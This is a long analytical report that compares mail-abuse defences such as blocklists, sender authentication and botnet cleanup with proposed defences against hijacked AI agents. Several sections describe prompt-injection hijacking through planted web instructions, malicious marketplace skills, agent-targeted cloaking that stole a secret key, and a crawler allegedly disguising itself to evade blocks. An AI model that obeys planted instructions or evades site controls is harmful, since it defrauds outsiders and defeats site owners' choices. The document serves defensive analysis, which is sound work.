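Listing also puts less pressure on the owner of an infected PC. The spam program connects directly to recipients' mail servers, while the owner's ordinary mail goes through the internet provider's server, so recipients can refuse the spam without the owner seeing an error. The list still protects recipients, but somebody else has to find the owner and get the computer cleaned.

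Open relays later made a partial return. Spamhaus created about 4,000 listings for them in 2012 and 2013 and was finding at least 10 to 20 newly abused relays a day. Spamhaus suggested that the specialised lists might have closed too early.

### ORBS and RRSS

Relay blocklists differed over when they could test somebody else's server. ORBS, run by Alan Brown in New Zealand, tested servers without permission. Al Iverson disliked this and started a rival list in early 1999, the Radparker Relay Spam Stopper (RRSS), with three different rules:

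- RRSS tested a server only after somebody had received spam from it.
- It published the spam and the test result.
- It removed any server when anybody asked.

Iverson estimated that RRSS protected more than 350,000 mailboxes at its peak. He accused Brown of listing servers that were not open relays and of arguing with their owners. Iverson was Brown's competitor, but Computerworld also reported that ORBS accepted manual entries for reasons other than open relaying.

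Testing in advance lets a list include a relay before any spammer uses it, whereas under the RRSS rule somebody has to receive spam first. But an advance test uses a stranger's server without permission, which may be illegal in some countries, and a listing then blocks the mail of an owner whose server has not yet harmed anyone. Lewis and Sergeant found little agreement on advance testing and chose the cautious rule that list operators must not scan without a specific reason, such as spam or a complaint.

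Companies now routinely scan the whole internet, and Censys and others have counted exposed agents this way. Publishing a count doesn't block anyone, but a blocklist built from the same scans would be closer to ORBS.

### Lawsuits against list operators

In 2001 the internet provider Xtra, a smaller provider called Actrix and the accounting firm KPMG sued Brown over their ORBS listings. A New Zealand court ordered him to remove the listings while the case continued. Brown said Xtra's servers were open relays, but Xtra denied it. Foreman also spoke to Tony Pelham, whose technical support company had lost business because Xtra users' mail did not reach him. Xtra's marketing manager said services like ORBS needed an objective auditor, because one individual could abuse them.

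ORBS closed soon afterwards. Iverson blamed the legal challenges, but Gifford reported that Brown's internet company, which had paid for the list, had run out of money. Brown blamed the prices charged by Telecom, Xtra's owner. Large providers such as America Online had been using a list that depended on one volunteer and his business. ORBS's successor, ORBZ, lasted only until March 2002. According to its operator's announcement on the Security Incidents mailing list (2002), he shut it down on the day he received a court notice from Michigan demanding information about its accounts.

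The largest award against a list operator was $11,715,000, which a US court ordered Spamhaus to pay to e360 Insight, a marketing company. The company won by default judgment, without a trial of its claims. The Seventh Circuit appeals court cancelled the award, and the lower court then set damages at $27,002. The appeals court reduced them to three dollars in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011). The company had based its calculation on lost revenue instead of lost profit, according to Justia's *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project* (2011).

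Spamhaus (2011) called the result a victory. But the case took five years, and because of the default, the courts never decided whether the listings were justified. A volunteer might not have been able to afford the same defence.

### Errors and innocent users

A blocklist treats an address as if it identified one responsible party, which is often wrong because many users can share an address at the same time and internet providers reassign addresses between customers.

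*Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) examined 151 public blocklists for reused IP addresses. About 60 per cent of the lists contained at least one address that several users shared, and 53 per cent contained at least one that changed hands frequently. However, a single such address was enough for a list to be counted. The researchers found 29,700 shared addresses among the 2.2 million they saw on the lists, or a little over 1 per cent.

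That figure is a minimum, because the method detected sharing only between users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing program. One listed address had at least 78 users. Some addresses stayed on a list for 44 days, the full length of the longer of the two measurement periods, so they may have been listed for longer.

APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) describes the same team's survey of 65 network operators. It found that 59 per cent used lists to block traffic directly, and 35 per cent used them to send suspicious traffic to a more sophisticated system for checking. Checking does less harm than direct blocking when the list is wrong.

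Address sharing has become more important since then. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, studied a week of traffic at a large content delivery network, which serves web pages for other sites. They looked for addresses whose traffic rose and fell over the day as smoothly as a large crowd's, which in their tests required about 75 subscribers. Fewer than 2 per cent of active IPv4 addresses (the older, shorter kind) met this standard, but they produced more than 40 per cent of the traffic. The proportion was rising. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, note that a single address can now represent hundreds or thousands of people.

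*Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023), a study of networks with more than 100,000 machines, found that blocklists also miss much malicious traffic because their operators try hard to avoid false accusations. Someone on a list can also escape it by changing address. Padmanabhan found that customers of the internet provider Orange received a new address after even the shortest outage, so restarting the router could be enough. The old address may then go to another customer.

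List operators made the worst errors. Several shut down their lists by adding every address on the internet, which forced administrators to stop using them. Lewis and Sergeant warned that servers still consulting such a list might refuse all mail.

### Testing an agent is harder than testing a relay

An open relay forwards a stranger's message every time, so one test message can prove that it is open and another can prove the repair. An agent may obey a planted instruction once and refuse it the next time. Suppose a list operator wanted to be 95 per cent sure that a repaired agent obeyed a test instruction less than 1 per cent of the time. The agent would have to refuse it 299 times in a row, because

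0.99<sup>299</sup> ≈ 0.05.

Even then, the result would apply only to that instruction, and an attacker could write a different one. An agent blocklist would have to rely more on reports of harm, which arrive only after the harm has happened. Publishing test results would also show attackers which agents are easiest to hijack.

An agent blocklist could contain at least five things: network addresses, signing keys, operator accounts, skills, and web domains that host planted instructions. The first three identify the agent or its operator, and the last two identify what hijacked it.

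### Network addresses and signing keys

Existing address lists can catch some hijacked agents. If an agent has installed a bot on its operator's computer, the bot's traffic comes from the operator's address, as with any infected PC. An open tool server that sends mail for strangers is also easy to list, because it behaves consistently and can be tested with a single message.

An address list works badly for agents that run on a provider's servers, because blocking the provider's addresses also stops ordinary visits, as it would have with the ChatGPT flaw that Flesch found. List operators might try to exempt shared addresses, but the method that Hsu and colleagues used to detect them looks for people's daily rhythm. It could miss an address that thousands of agents share, because agents can work all night.

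Phishing mail from a hijacked agent usually reaches the victim through the operator's normal mail service. The victim's server receives it from that service's address, and blocking the address would also block the service's other customers. The attacker does not need a new address if there is another agent to hijack. If the attacker's instructions are on a popular web page, another agent may read them within minutes.

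A blocklist can be more precise if it lists signing keys instead of addresses. An agent or its provider can sign each request with a secret key, and a website can check the signature. If each agent has its own key, the site can refuse one agent and still accept others from the same address. But if a provider uses one key for all its customers, blocking that key blocks all of them, as blocking the provider's address would.

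A hijacked agent signs the attacker's requests with its genuine key, so a blocklist of keys would catch repeated abuse by the same agent. It would also block the operator's legitimate work, possibly long after the planted text was gone. That might push the operator to act, as relay listings did, if the refusal explained the reason. How fast an attacker could get a new key depends on who issues keys and what they check. But an attacker who hijacks agents can move on to another agent and use its key, just as an attacker who needs new addresses can.

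### Operator accounts

A provider can suspend the account behind a hijacked agent, which stops all the work the agent does through that provider, whatever addresses, websites or mail services it uses to reach victims. A third party cannot compile a blocklist of these accounts, because it normally sees only the agent's request or message and not the account behind it.

Suspending an account can also affect many innocent people, because a company's whole staff may share it, as with the open gateways that Symantec's attackers looked for. Suspending a single agent or cancelling a single permission would do less damage.

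Suspending an account forces an attacker who paid for it or stole it to get another, but it doesn't stop one who plants instructions and waits for other people's agents to read them, since that attacker needs no account. Providers could share lists of suspended operators, but most people listed would be victims whose agents were hijacked, and a false entry could shut someone out of several services at once. The lists also would not cover agents that run entirely on local models.

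### Skills

A skill blocklist works earlier, because it can stop an agent from installing the instructions that would hijack it. Vuksan (2026) argued in a commentary, *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, that nearly all of the year's agent incidents had come through the software supply chain, meaning the packages and other components that programs download. If so, listing packages would probably prevent more harm than listing agents.

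ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, has used a blocklist since February 2026. According to TechInformed, it calculates a fingerprint of each uploaded skill and compares it with the records of VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. If VirusTotal has no earlier analysis, it examines the skill with an AI tool. OpenClaw says ClawHub approves harmless skills, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub also rescans every active skill daily.

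A fingerprint identifies only an exact copy, so an attacker can avoid a match by changing a single character. It is more useful to list a part of the attack that is hard to change. OpenSourceMalware found one account with several hundred malicious skills, many under similar names, and almost 7,000 downloads. In one wave of 353 skills, 341 contained instructions for the user to download a program from the same GitHub project, and the other 12 used a second project. Listing those two projects would have disabled the whole wave, at least until the attacker moved the program.

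The skill itself may contain no harmful code. VirusTotal (2026) described one with instructions for Windows users to download a password-protected archive from GitHub and run the program inside. A scanner that examined only the skill's files would have missed the program, and the password would also have stopped many scanners from opening the archive.

The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that OpenClaw's maintainers admitted scanning was "not a silver bullet". Unit 42, a security research team, later found five malicious skills that had got past the scanning between February and May 2026. One evaded both scanners because its author had made the file too large for them. After Unit 42 reported the skills, ClawHub deleted them and banned the accounts.

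The number of innocent skills on such a list depends on how strict it is. Snyk (2026), a software security company, estimated that a recently installed skill had a 13 per cent chance of containing a critical security flaw. A list that treated every such flaw as an attack would block about one skill in eight, many of them probably by careless but honest authors. ClawHub's warnings avoid some of this harm. According to OpenClaw's *API and trust*, authors can also request a new scan if they think a decision was wrong. This is the closest existing equivalent of removal from a mail blocklist.

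### Web domains that host planted instructions

An agent's program could check a domain against a blocklist before opening a page, much as a mail server checks an address. Spamhaus Technology already supplies data on domains linked to phishing and malicious software, with a score and an expiry date for each. A list of domains with planted instructions could work the same way, protecting the agents that consult it and the people those agents might otherwise harm.

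An agent blocklist would need a narrow definition of what to list, because few of the hidden instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were destructive, and many were meant to keep AI systems away or protect a site's content. Listing every page with hidden instructions would mostly punish owners who had attacked nobody, although some might welcome losing AI visitors.

Attackers can also replace domains easily. People registered almost 85 million domains in 2025, and about 8.5 million of them later appeared on a security blocklist, according to Risky Bulletin's *A tenth of all new domains last year were malicious* (2026). The researchers who counted them thought the real number of malicious domains might be twice as high. An agent could treat new domains with suspicion, but it would then also avoid many new businesses.

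An attacker can avoid paying for a domain by posting on a well-known site such as Reddit or GitHub, which nobody would block for one bad page. Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #22* (2026) reported thousands of pages promoting fake game cheats on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A blocklist would have to name the individual page or repository, and the attacker could create another within minutes. The site's owner is better able to stop this because it can delete the pages and close the account that made them.

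### A threat list that agents apply themselves

No widely used public list of hijacked agents appears to exist as of December 2026. The closest thing to a blocklist run for and by agents is MoltThreats, a skill from the PromptIntel project. Agents that install it can report attacks, download a list of threats and apply its rules to their own actions, according to ClawHub's *MoltThreats*. The rules can cover skills, tool servers and network connections.

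*MoltThreats* has had little use so far. The counters on its ClawHub page suggest 2,600 downloads but only eight installations. VirusTotal rated the skill harmless, while OpenClaw's scanner flagged it as suspicious because its settings did not match its description. The scanner's report also included advice for operators to consider whether an outside list should have so much control over an agent, and to keep a way to override the list.

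That is good advice, given what happened to mail servers when the operators of their blocklists decided to block the whole internet. A mail server receives only a code from its blocklist, whereas MoltThreats gives an agent rules written in ordinary language and updates a file that the agent then follows. Anyone who took over the list could therefore use it to send the agent orders, as the outsider in *Agents of Chaos* did with an editable document. A hijacked agent could also submit false reports about innocent sites, unless PromptIntel checked each report before publishing it.

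## Proving who is calling: sender authentication, reputation and agent identity

Blocking, limiting or trusting a sender requires knowing who it is, and a network address often does not show that. Mail engineers therefore built ways to check a sender's domain name. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, is working on an equivalent for agents.

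### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

A mail message carries two sender addresses. The sending server gives one of them, the return address, when it connects. The other is in the From line, which the recipient sees. SMTP lets a sender put anything in either. Suppose John at bar.com writes to Jones at xyz.com again. Three standards help xyz.com decide whether the message really comes from bar.com:

- **SPF (Sender Policy Framework).** bar.com publishes a list of the network addresses that may send its mail. xyz.com takes the domain from the return address, looks up the list and checks whether the connecting machine is on it.
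- **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).** bar.com's server signs the text and some of the header lines with a private key. xyz.com fetches the matching public key from bar.com's entry in the domain name system and checks the signature, which fails if anyone has changed the signed parts.
- **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance).** xyz.com checks that the domain in the From line matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. bar.com also publishes a policy on failures, which can ask receivers to do nothing, treat the message as suspicious or refuse it.

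The results depend on how the message reaches xyz.com:

| What happens to a message with John's address in the From line | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| bar.com sends it directly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| foo.com, the backup server, passes it on | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A spammer sends it from the spammer's own domain | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| An intruder sends it from John's mailbox | Pass | Pass | Pass |

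In the second row, SPF fails because foo.com is not on bar.com's list of permitted senders. The DKIM signature stays valid because foo.com adds only a line of trace information. In the third row, SPF and DKIM correctly confirm the spammer's domain, and only DMARC compares that domain with the one Jones sees.

### Why reputation needs a stable identity

A spammer can buy a domain and set up all three standards for it, so passing them does not show that a message is wanted. But passing does give the receiver a reliable name under which to track a sender's history.

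According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail adds up all the mail from one primary domain, including its subdomains, and calculates the share that recipients report as spam. A company therefore cannot escape notice by dividing its mail between subdomains. Large senders should stay below 0.1 per cent and never reach 0.3 per cent, which is 15 reports a day for a domain that sends 5,000 messages a day. A domain that exceeds 0.3 per cent loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until it has stayed below that rate for seven days in a row.

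A spammer can abandon a domain with a bad record and register another. The new domain also lacks a good record, and Google expects senders to increase their volume gradually. Reputation therefore has the most influence on senders who would lose something by starting again.

### The bulk-sender rules of 2024 and 2025

For years, senders could ignore these standards with few consequences. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that Gmail users received 75 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages after Gmail began to require some form of authentication in 2022. It also announced stricter rules from February 2024 for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. These bulk senders need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, although they can choose a DMARC policy that requires no action from receivers. They must also keep spam reports low and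 let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click.

Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, but without a fixed threshold. Mailgun, a mail delivery company, quotes Yahoo's Marcel Becker as saying that someone who sends 4,999 messages still has to comply. Microsoft followed in May 2025 with authentication requirements for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com and its other consumer mail services. Gmail stepped up its enforcement in November 2025 with temporary and permanent rejections.

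Google later reported that Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages, and 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail, which sells authentication services, saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of that year. Senders reacted quickly because they needed to keep access to Gmail's users.

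The figures show that more senders identified themselves, not that fraud fell. The 265 billion missing messages come to roughly a billion a day. Even if all of them had been spam, that is small compared with the nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day that Gmail was already blocking in 2023.

### Mail from a compromised mailbox

The last row of the table matters most for agents. If an intruder steals John's password, or a stranger's instructions hijack the agent that answers his mail, bar.com's server sends and signs the message as usual. All three checks correctly pass, because the message did come from bar.com. The message to the user's mother in the experiment by Li and colleagues would have passed for the same reason.

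Reputation does not help much here, because a hijacked agent that writes to three of John's friends adds at most three spam reports to bar.com's record. John's mail provider can tell which account sent the message, but the three checks confirm only the domain.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Websites currently identify agents by their network addresses or by a label called the user agent, such as "ChatGPT-User". Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare, a company that handles visitors' requests for many websites, pointed out at a July 2025 meeting that anyone can claim any label (meeting minutes, IETF 2025).

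Web Bot Auth replaces the label with a signature. The current version is a draft by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*; Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Suppose an agent from signer.example.com wants a page from origin.example.com:

1. The agent's provider creates a private key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed place on signer.example.com.
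2. The agent uses the private key to sign the name of the site it is about to visit and the location of the directory. The signature includes an expiry time and identifies the key.
3. The agent sends its request with three extra lines, which contain the signature, a description of what it covers and the directory's location.
4. The site fetches the directory, unless it has a recent copy, and checks the signature with the public key.
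5. If the signature is valid, the site knows that the sender holds a key published by signer.example.com. The site then decides whether to answer, limit or refuse the request.

The method closely resembles DKIM, but the key is on a website instead of in the domain name system. It has no counterpart to a DMARC policy, so a provider cannot use it to ask sites to refuse unsigned requests made in the provider's name. Under the draft, a site can conclude nothing about the sender from a missing signature.

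The minimum permitted signature covers the site's name but not the page or the contents of the request. Anyone who observes it can reuse it for other requests to the same site until it expires, which should be within 24 hours. An agent can prevent most of this reuse by signing more of the request.

An attacker could also use the check in step 4 to reflect traffic onto a victim. The attacker would send requests to thousands of sites and name the victim's server as the directory, and each site would try to fetch keys from that server. Meunier and Major advise sites to store results, limit how many directories they fetch at once and give up after a set time.

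### Adoption in late 2026

The IETF set up a working group for this task in October 2025. The group planned to submit a finished authentication standard for approval by April 2026, according to its charter in IETF's *WG Action* (2025). At its November meeting, several participants questioned what problem the group was trying to solve, and the chairs postponed the detailed proposals, according to minutes from IETF (2025). The group adopted Meunier and Major's text, which may still change, as its working draft only on 1 September 2026, according to the history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

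Companies are already using signed requests, although the standard is not finished. Cloudflare runs one programme for registered bots and another for agents that sign their requests, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026). Akamai, which also handles traffic for large websites, checks signatures for its customers and lets them allow, challenge, delay or block signed visitors. Most web requests still carry no signature.

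Providers have a good reason to prove their identity. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited 4,705 popular sites in October 2026 with a program that changed only its label. Compared with visits labelled as Chrome, 21.2 per cent of sites refused "ChatGPT-User" and 5.7 per cent refused an unknown research bot. When the same program claimed to be Chrome, 61 per cent of the refusals of AI labels disappeared, so agents that label themselves honestly lose access they would keep by posing as a browser.

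The researchers then used Anthropic's real fetching service to request 180 pages on which their imitation of it had been blocked, and it retrieved 77 per cent of them. Sites recognised the service by its published network addresses, so this did not test signatures, but it shows how much access a provable identity can bring. Signatures would let small developers who cannot afford their own address ranges prove their identity too.

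### Identifiers that lead back to an operator

A Web Bot Auth signature usually identifies a provider, which may have millions of customers, but a victim needs to know which customer's agent was responsible.

Chan and colleagues proposed a more precise identifier in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have its own ID, which people dealing with the system could use to look up information about it. An investigator could learn whom to question after an incident, and a victim could find out whom to ask to shut down a malfunctioning system. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most justified where a system makes payments or contacts people, which is also where a hijacked agent can do outsiders the most harm.

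With such an ID, the mother who received a false plea for rent money could report the exact session that produced it. The provider could then look for the planted text in that session's records without searching the whole account. The provider would need to keep a record linking the ID to the operator, but would not have to tell her the operator's name.

The nearest thing in the IETF's work is the "Signature Agent Card" in *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a file in which an agent's provider or developer can describe the agent's purpose, keys and expected rate of requests. The card builds on an existing software registration format, which has a field for contact details. A dishonest developer can enter false information, and a card that describes a whole service does not identify one customer's agent.

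In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to AI agents. In the paper, the centre asked how an organisation should identify its agents, limit what they may do and keep records that link their actions to a responsible person. Such records would help with tracing, but an outside victim would still need a way to reach the organisation that holds them.

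### A hijacked agent signs with a valid key

Like mail from John's mailbox, a hijacked agent's request carries a genuine signature. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. It also does not show that a language model was involved, because an ordinary script can use an agent's identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* points out.

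Flesch found that OpenAI's link-fetching service could send 5,000 requests to one victim. If the service had signed them, all the signatures would have been valid, but the victim could have counted requests by signer instead of by network address. With a limit of 60 a minute for each signer, it would have answered 60 and refused the other 4,940. The limit would also have applied to the service's other users, so an attacker could have deliberately used up the allowance to block them.

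A signature also helps the victim trace the attack, because it identifies the provider whose records to request. It is better evidence than a user-agent label, which the attacker could have forged.

A provider can revoke a key by removing it from its directory, but sites keep accepting the key until they refresh their copies, which can take a day in the draft's example. The provider can stop a hijacked agent sooner by suspending its access to the model.

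All of these measures take effect after the agent has begun to misbehave. They can shorten a flood or a long series of fraudulent posts, but a false complaint submitted through a web form needs only one request.

Web Bot Auth also does not cover some attacks. The IETF group's charter covers websites meant for people and excludes other protocols, programming interfaces and connections between agents. Web Bot Auth therefore adds nothing to the checks on a phishing email and does not protect an open tool server. If an agent installs a bot on its operator's computer, the bot can send unsigned requests or, if the computer stores the agent's signing key, copy the key.

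Meunier and Major recommend a separate key for each automated client, but warn that a key tied to one person can be used to track that person. If Jones is the only user of his agent, a key that lets a site block only his agent also lets the site recognise Jones.

### Loss of anonymity

At the November 2025 meeting, the security engineer Eric Rescorla objected that the group might destroy anonymous browsing. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, that checks the prices a shop shows anonymous visitors. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it or show it different prices. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, add that employers and landlords could block bots that look for discrimination.

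Meunier and Major's draft leaves signing voluntary and does not authenticate human users. This only partly answers the objection, because sites can make unsigned visits very inconvenient. Chen and colleagues found that about a tenth of the sites that served a full browser refused a simpler program, even when it identified itself as Chrome. People who run their own agents could lose access in the same way if sites came to expect signatures.

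Rescorla and Barnes propose anonymous credentials instead. An operator registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the operator meets certain conditions, such as being a registered company or paying $100. The agent can then prove to a site that the anchor has approved it, without showing which of the anchor's customers it is. The site then issues a credential for a limited number of requests. With one approval, the agent can obtain only one credential per site in a given period, so it cannot avoid the limit by asking again.

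With this system, a site could slow down a hijacked agent without learning whose it was. But the site could not put the agent on a deny list or link its visits, and the anchor could not trace it either. Rescorla and Barnes accept this loss in exchange for anonymity. The agenda for the group's July meeting gave the signed and anonymous proposals 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026). The two could serve different purposes. Anonymous credentials suit agents that read public pages, where the main danger is too many requests. When an agent submits a complaint or makes a payment, a single request can do serious harm, and the person harmed has a stronger claim to know who is responsible.

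### Pages that only agents see

Cloaking means showing different visitors different versions of a page. Spammers have long used it to show search engines a harmless page and people a fraudulent one. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) used cloaking against AI agents. His test site showed people ordinary technical documentation. When it detected an agent, it showed a request to prove the agent's identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer.

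The attack succeeded against the coding agent Cursor with each of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This was a small demonstration on an internal site, and it stole from the operator, but the same method could deliver instructions to attack somebody else. A user who opened the page would see nothing wrong. Neither would a security company if the site classified its scanner as a human visitor, so a blocklist of harmful pages could easily miss the page.

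A signature makes cloaking easier because the site can identify whose agent is visiting, and an attacker could prepare different text for each provider. Zychlinski advised developers to vary their agents' technical characteristics so that the agents blend in with human visitors, which conflicts with Web Bot Auth, where agents identify themselves.

But agents without signatures are often recognisable too. Many already identify themselves with a label, and others can be detected by the software they run on or by unnatural mouse movements. *FP-Agent* (2026) and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) both study how to identify agents from such traces. An agent that left out the signature would therefore lose the benefits of a provable identity and gain only limited protection from cloaking.

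Cloaking aimed at agents also appears to be rare so far. Chen and colleagues found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text they did not show to browsers. Two served documentation to coding agents, one added an introduction for AI readers, and the fourth, a major news publisher, inserted a bank's sponsored text. None of this text was an attempt to hijack an agent. However, the study covered popular sites, where attackers have less control. Its program also could not use a provider's real addresses or signatures, so it would have missed a site that cloaked its pages only for verified agents.

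The researchers recommend that AI services also fetch each page as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. The comparison needs careful calibration because pages change between visits, and a simple version flagged 7.2 per cent of sites by chance. The second visit should also come from an unrelated network address, or a malicious site might recognise it as the same visitor.

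### Who decides an agent's standing

A signature proves who is calling, but someone still has to decide how to treat the caller. The IETF group's charter excludes "tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots". In practice, companies that handle incoming traffic for websites make much of that decision. Cloudflare and Akamai serve 49 per cent of the sites that Chen and colleagues studied and account for 75 per cent of the refusals.

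In August 2025, Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Customers had complained that Perplexity was reading pages they had told it not to visit. Cloudflare set up new websites that barred all crawlers, asked Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. Cloudflare reported that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity sent others that posed as Chrome and used IP addresses outside its published range. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page at a user's request should not count as a crawler.

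Cloudflare's test was reasonable, and the company published its method. But Cloudflare both made the accusation and judged the evidence, and it sells site owners tools to block or charge AI companies. Since July 2025 it has blocked AI training crawlers by default on new domains, according to its *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Owners can change that setting, but many people never change defaults. Chen and colleagues found that 88 per cent of refusals to agents' fetchers came from sites whose published rules did not bar them.

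Xtra's manager made a similar complaint about ORBS in 2001, when she asked for an objective auditor. Gmail judges senders too, but it publishes a numerical limit and tells senders what to do if they exceed it. Rescorla and Barnes suggest having several anchors with published conditions, which would at least let sites choose whose judgment to rely on. At the November meeting, however, Nottingham saw a risk of centralisation because reputation builds up over time, and Gillmor feared a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". John Levine, who wrote the guide to mail blocklists, pointed out that email reputation had taken three decades to develop and was still not perfect.

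Hijacking makes these decisions harder. Cloudflare accused Perplexity itself of misconduct, but a provider whose customers' agents are hijacked to attack a website may be partly a victim. Removing that provider from a verified list would penalise all its customers, while ignoring the attacks would give it little reason to improve. It would be fairer to judge the provider by how quickly it stops a hijacked agent after someone reports it. An outside judge could measure this only if the provider received such reports and recorded its responses.

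## Reporting abuse and cleaning up infected machines and agents

Infected machines were a problem long before hijacked agents. Network operators have a routine for reporting and repairing these machines, and researchers have measured how well it works.

### From complaint to repair

The victim of an infected machine usually knows only its network address. Getting from that address to a repair takes five steps:

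1. The victim, or an organisation that watches for abuse, records the address and the time.
2. A public registry shows which network the address belongs to and whom to contact there.
3. The network's operator, often a broadband company, looks up which customer was using the address at that time.
4. The company tells the customer about the infection and may restrict the connection.
5. The customer removes the malicious program and closes the hole that let it in.

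The Shadowserver Foundation does the first two steps in bulk. It sends network operators a daily list of compromised machines on their networks, and it also scans for exposed AI attack tools.

This can work because most infected home devices are on relatively few networks. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied Mirai, malicious software that takes over cameras, routers and other household devices. Between January 2016 and April 2018 they saw infected addresses on 21,196 networks. Consumer broadband providers held 87.6 per cent of those addresses but ran at most about 2,050 of the networks. The addresses outnumber the devices because home connections often change address. Even so, a reporting service that reached only these providers, about a tenth of the networks, could cover most of the infections.

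### How cleanup time affects the size of a botnet

If new infections and repairs continue at a steady pace, the number of machines under an attacker's control settles at

compromised machines = new compromises per day × average days until cleaned.

If an attacker compromises 1,000 machines a day and each stays infected for an average of 30 days, the attacker controls 30,000 machines at any one time. Cutting the average to 3 days reduces that to 3,000, even though the attacker puts in the same effort.

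The length of an infection is counted from the compromise, not from the complaint. If an infection takes 25 days to notice and 5 to clean, cleaning twice as fast shortens it only from 30 days to 27.5. A machine reinfected in the same way counts as a new compromise, so quick cleaning achieves little if the vulnerability isn't fixed.

### Conficker after six years

Conficker was a worm that began spreading between Windows computers in late 2008. Defenders took over the domain names it contacted for instructions and directed them to their own server, called a sinkhole. The attackers lost control, but the infected computers kept contacting the sinkhole, so researchers could count them for years.

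Nearly a million machines were still infected six years into the cleanup of the Conficker botnet, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by about 0.9 per cent a week, or 37 per cent a year. At that rate an infection lasts 111 weeks on average (1 / 0.009), so a botnet that gained 1,000 machines a day would level off at about 778,000.

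Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Ireland, had set up national programmes to help people clean their computers. According to The Register (2015), Asghari and colleagues were disappointed to find no evidence that the leading programmes had sped up the cleanup. Differences between countries, such as level of technological development and use of unlicensed software, explained much of the variation. The researchers also considered whether some of the decline in infections came from people upgrading Windows or buying a new computer.

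Conficker was a hard test for these programmes because the sinkhole had already made it mostly harmless. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may not have thought cleanup worth the effort. But a computer with an old infection is often open to new ones, and about 284,000 of the machines also carried GameOver Zeus, another botnet's software.

### A trial of quarantine

Çetin and colleagues tested whether telling customers about an infection helps get it cleaned up. They worked with a European internet provider that has several million customers and receives Shadowserver's daily list. The provider normally puts an infected customer's connection in a "walled garden", a quarantine that blocks all but 41 websites, among them antivirus services, webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. Customers who try to visit any other site see a warning with instructions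 for cleaning the device.

Customers can release themselves from quarantine by filling in a form that describes what they did, but they lose this option after two further quarantines within 30 days. They can also ask the provider's staff for help or wait 30 days for automatic release.

Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups:

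| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

Email made no measurable difference. Quarantine clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had about 40 customers. Customers cannot easily overlook a blocked connection, and they have a strong reason to get it back.

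Part of the reason for the high rate in the group that received no notice is that Mirai exists only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removes it. The researchers expected many of these devices to catch it again, because vulnerable devices in their laboratory did so within minutes. Yet only 5 of 97 customers from an earlier stage of the study had another infection in the following five months, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Many customers had not even understood the problem, and some ran antivirus software on their PC to cure an infected camera or similar device.

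On the provider's business network, where nobody received a notice, 58 per cent of customers were clean after 14 days and the median infection lasted 198 hours. The researchers suspected that businesses switch their devices off less often. Agents may be similar, since many people leave them running day and night.

The provider also never heard about most of the infections. A system monitoring unused internet addresses detected about 150 infected customers a day, while Shadowserver detected only around a tenth as many. The 92 per cent therefore applies only to customers whose infections had been reported.

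### The campaign against time-server reflectors

The most successful cleanup on record involved reflectors. Many servers that computers use to set their clocks supported a command, monlist, that listed up to 600 recent visitors. Attackers used it to turn small requests into very large responses. Owners could switch the command off without affecting the clock service, but most did not know about the danger.

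For *Exit from Hell?*, Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues scanned the internet for these servers every week from November 2013. They helped security organisations and the manufacturer Cisco write public advisories, and sent lists of vulnerable addresses to hundreds of large internet providers, national response teams and services such as Shadowserver. The number of servers that answered monlist fell from 1,651,199 in mid-December to 126,080 on 24 February 2014, a drop of 92.4 per cent in ten weeks. By June it was 87,463.

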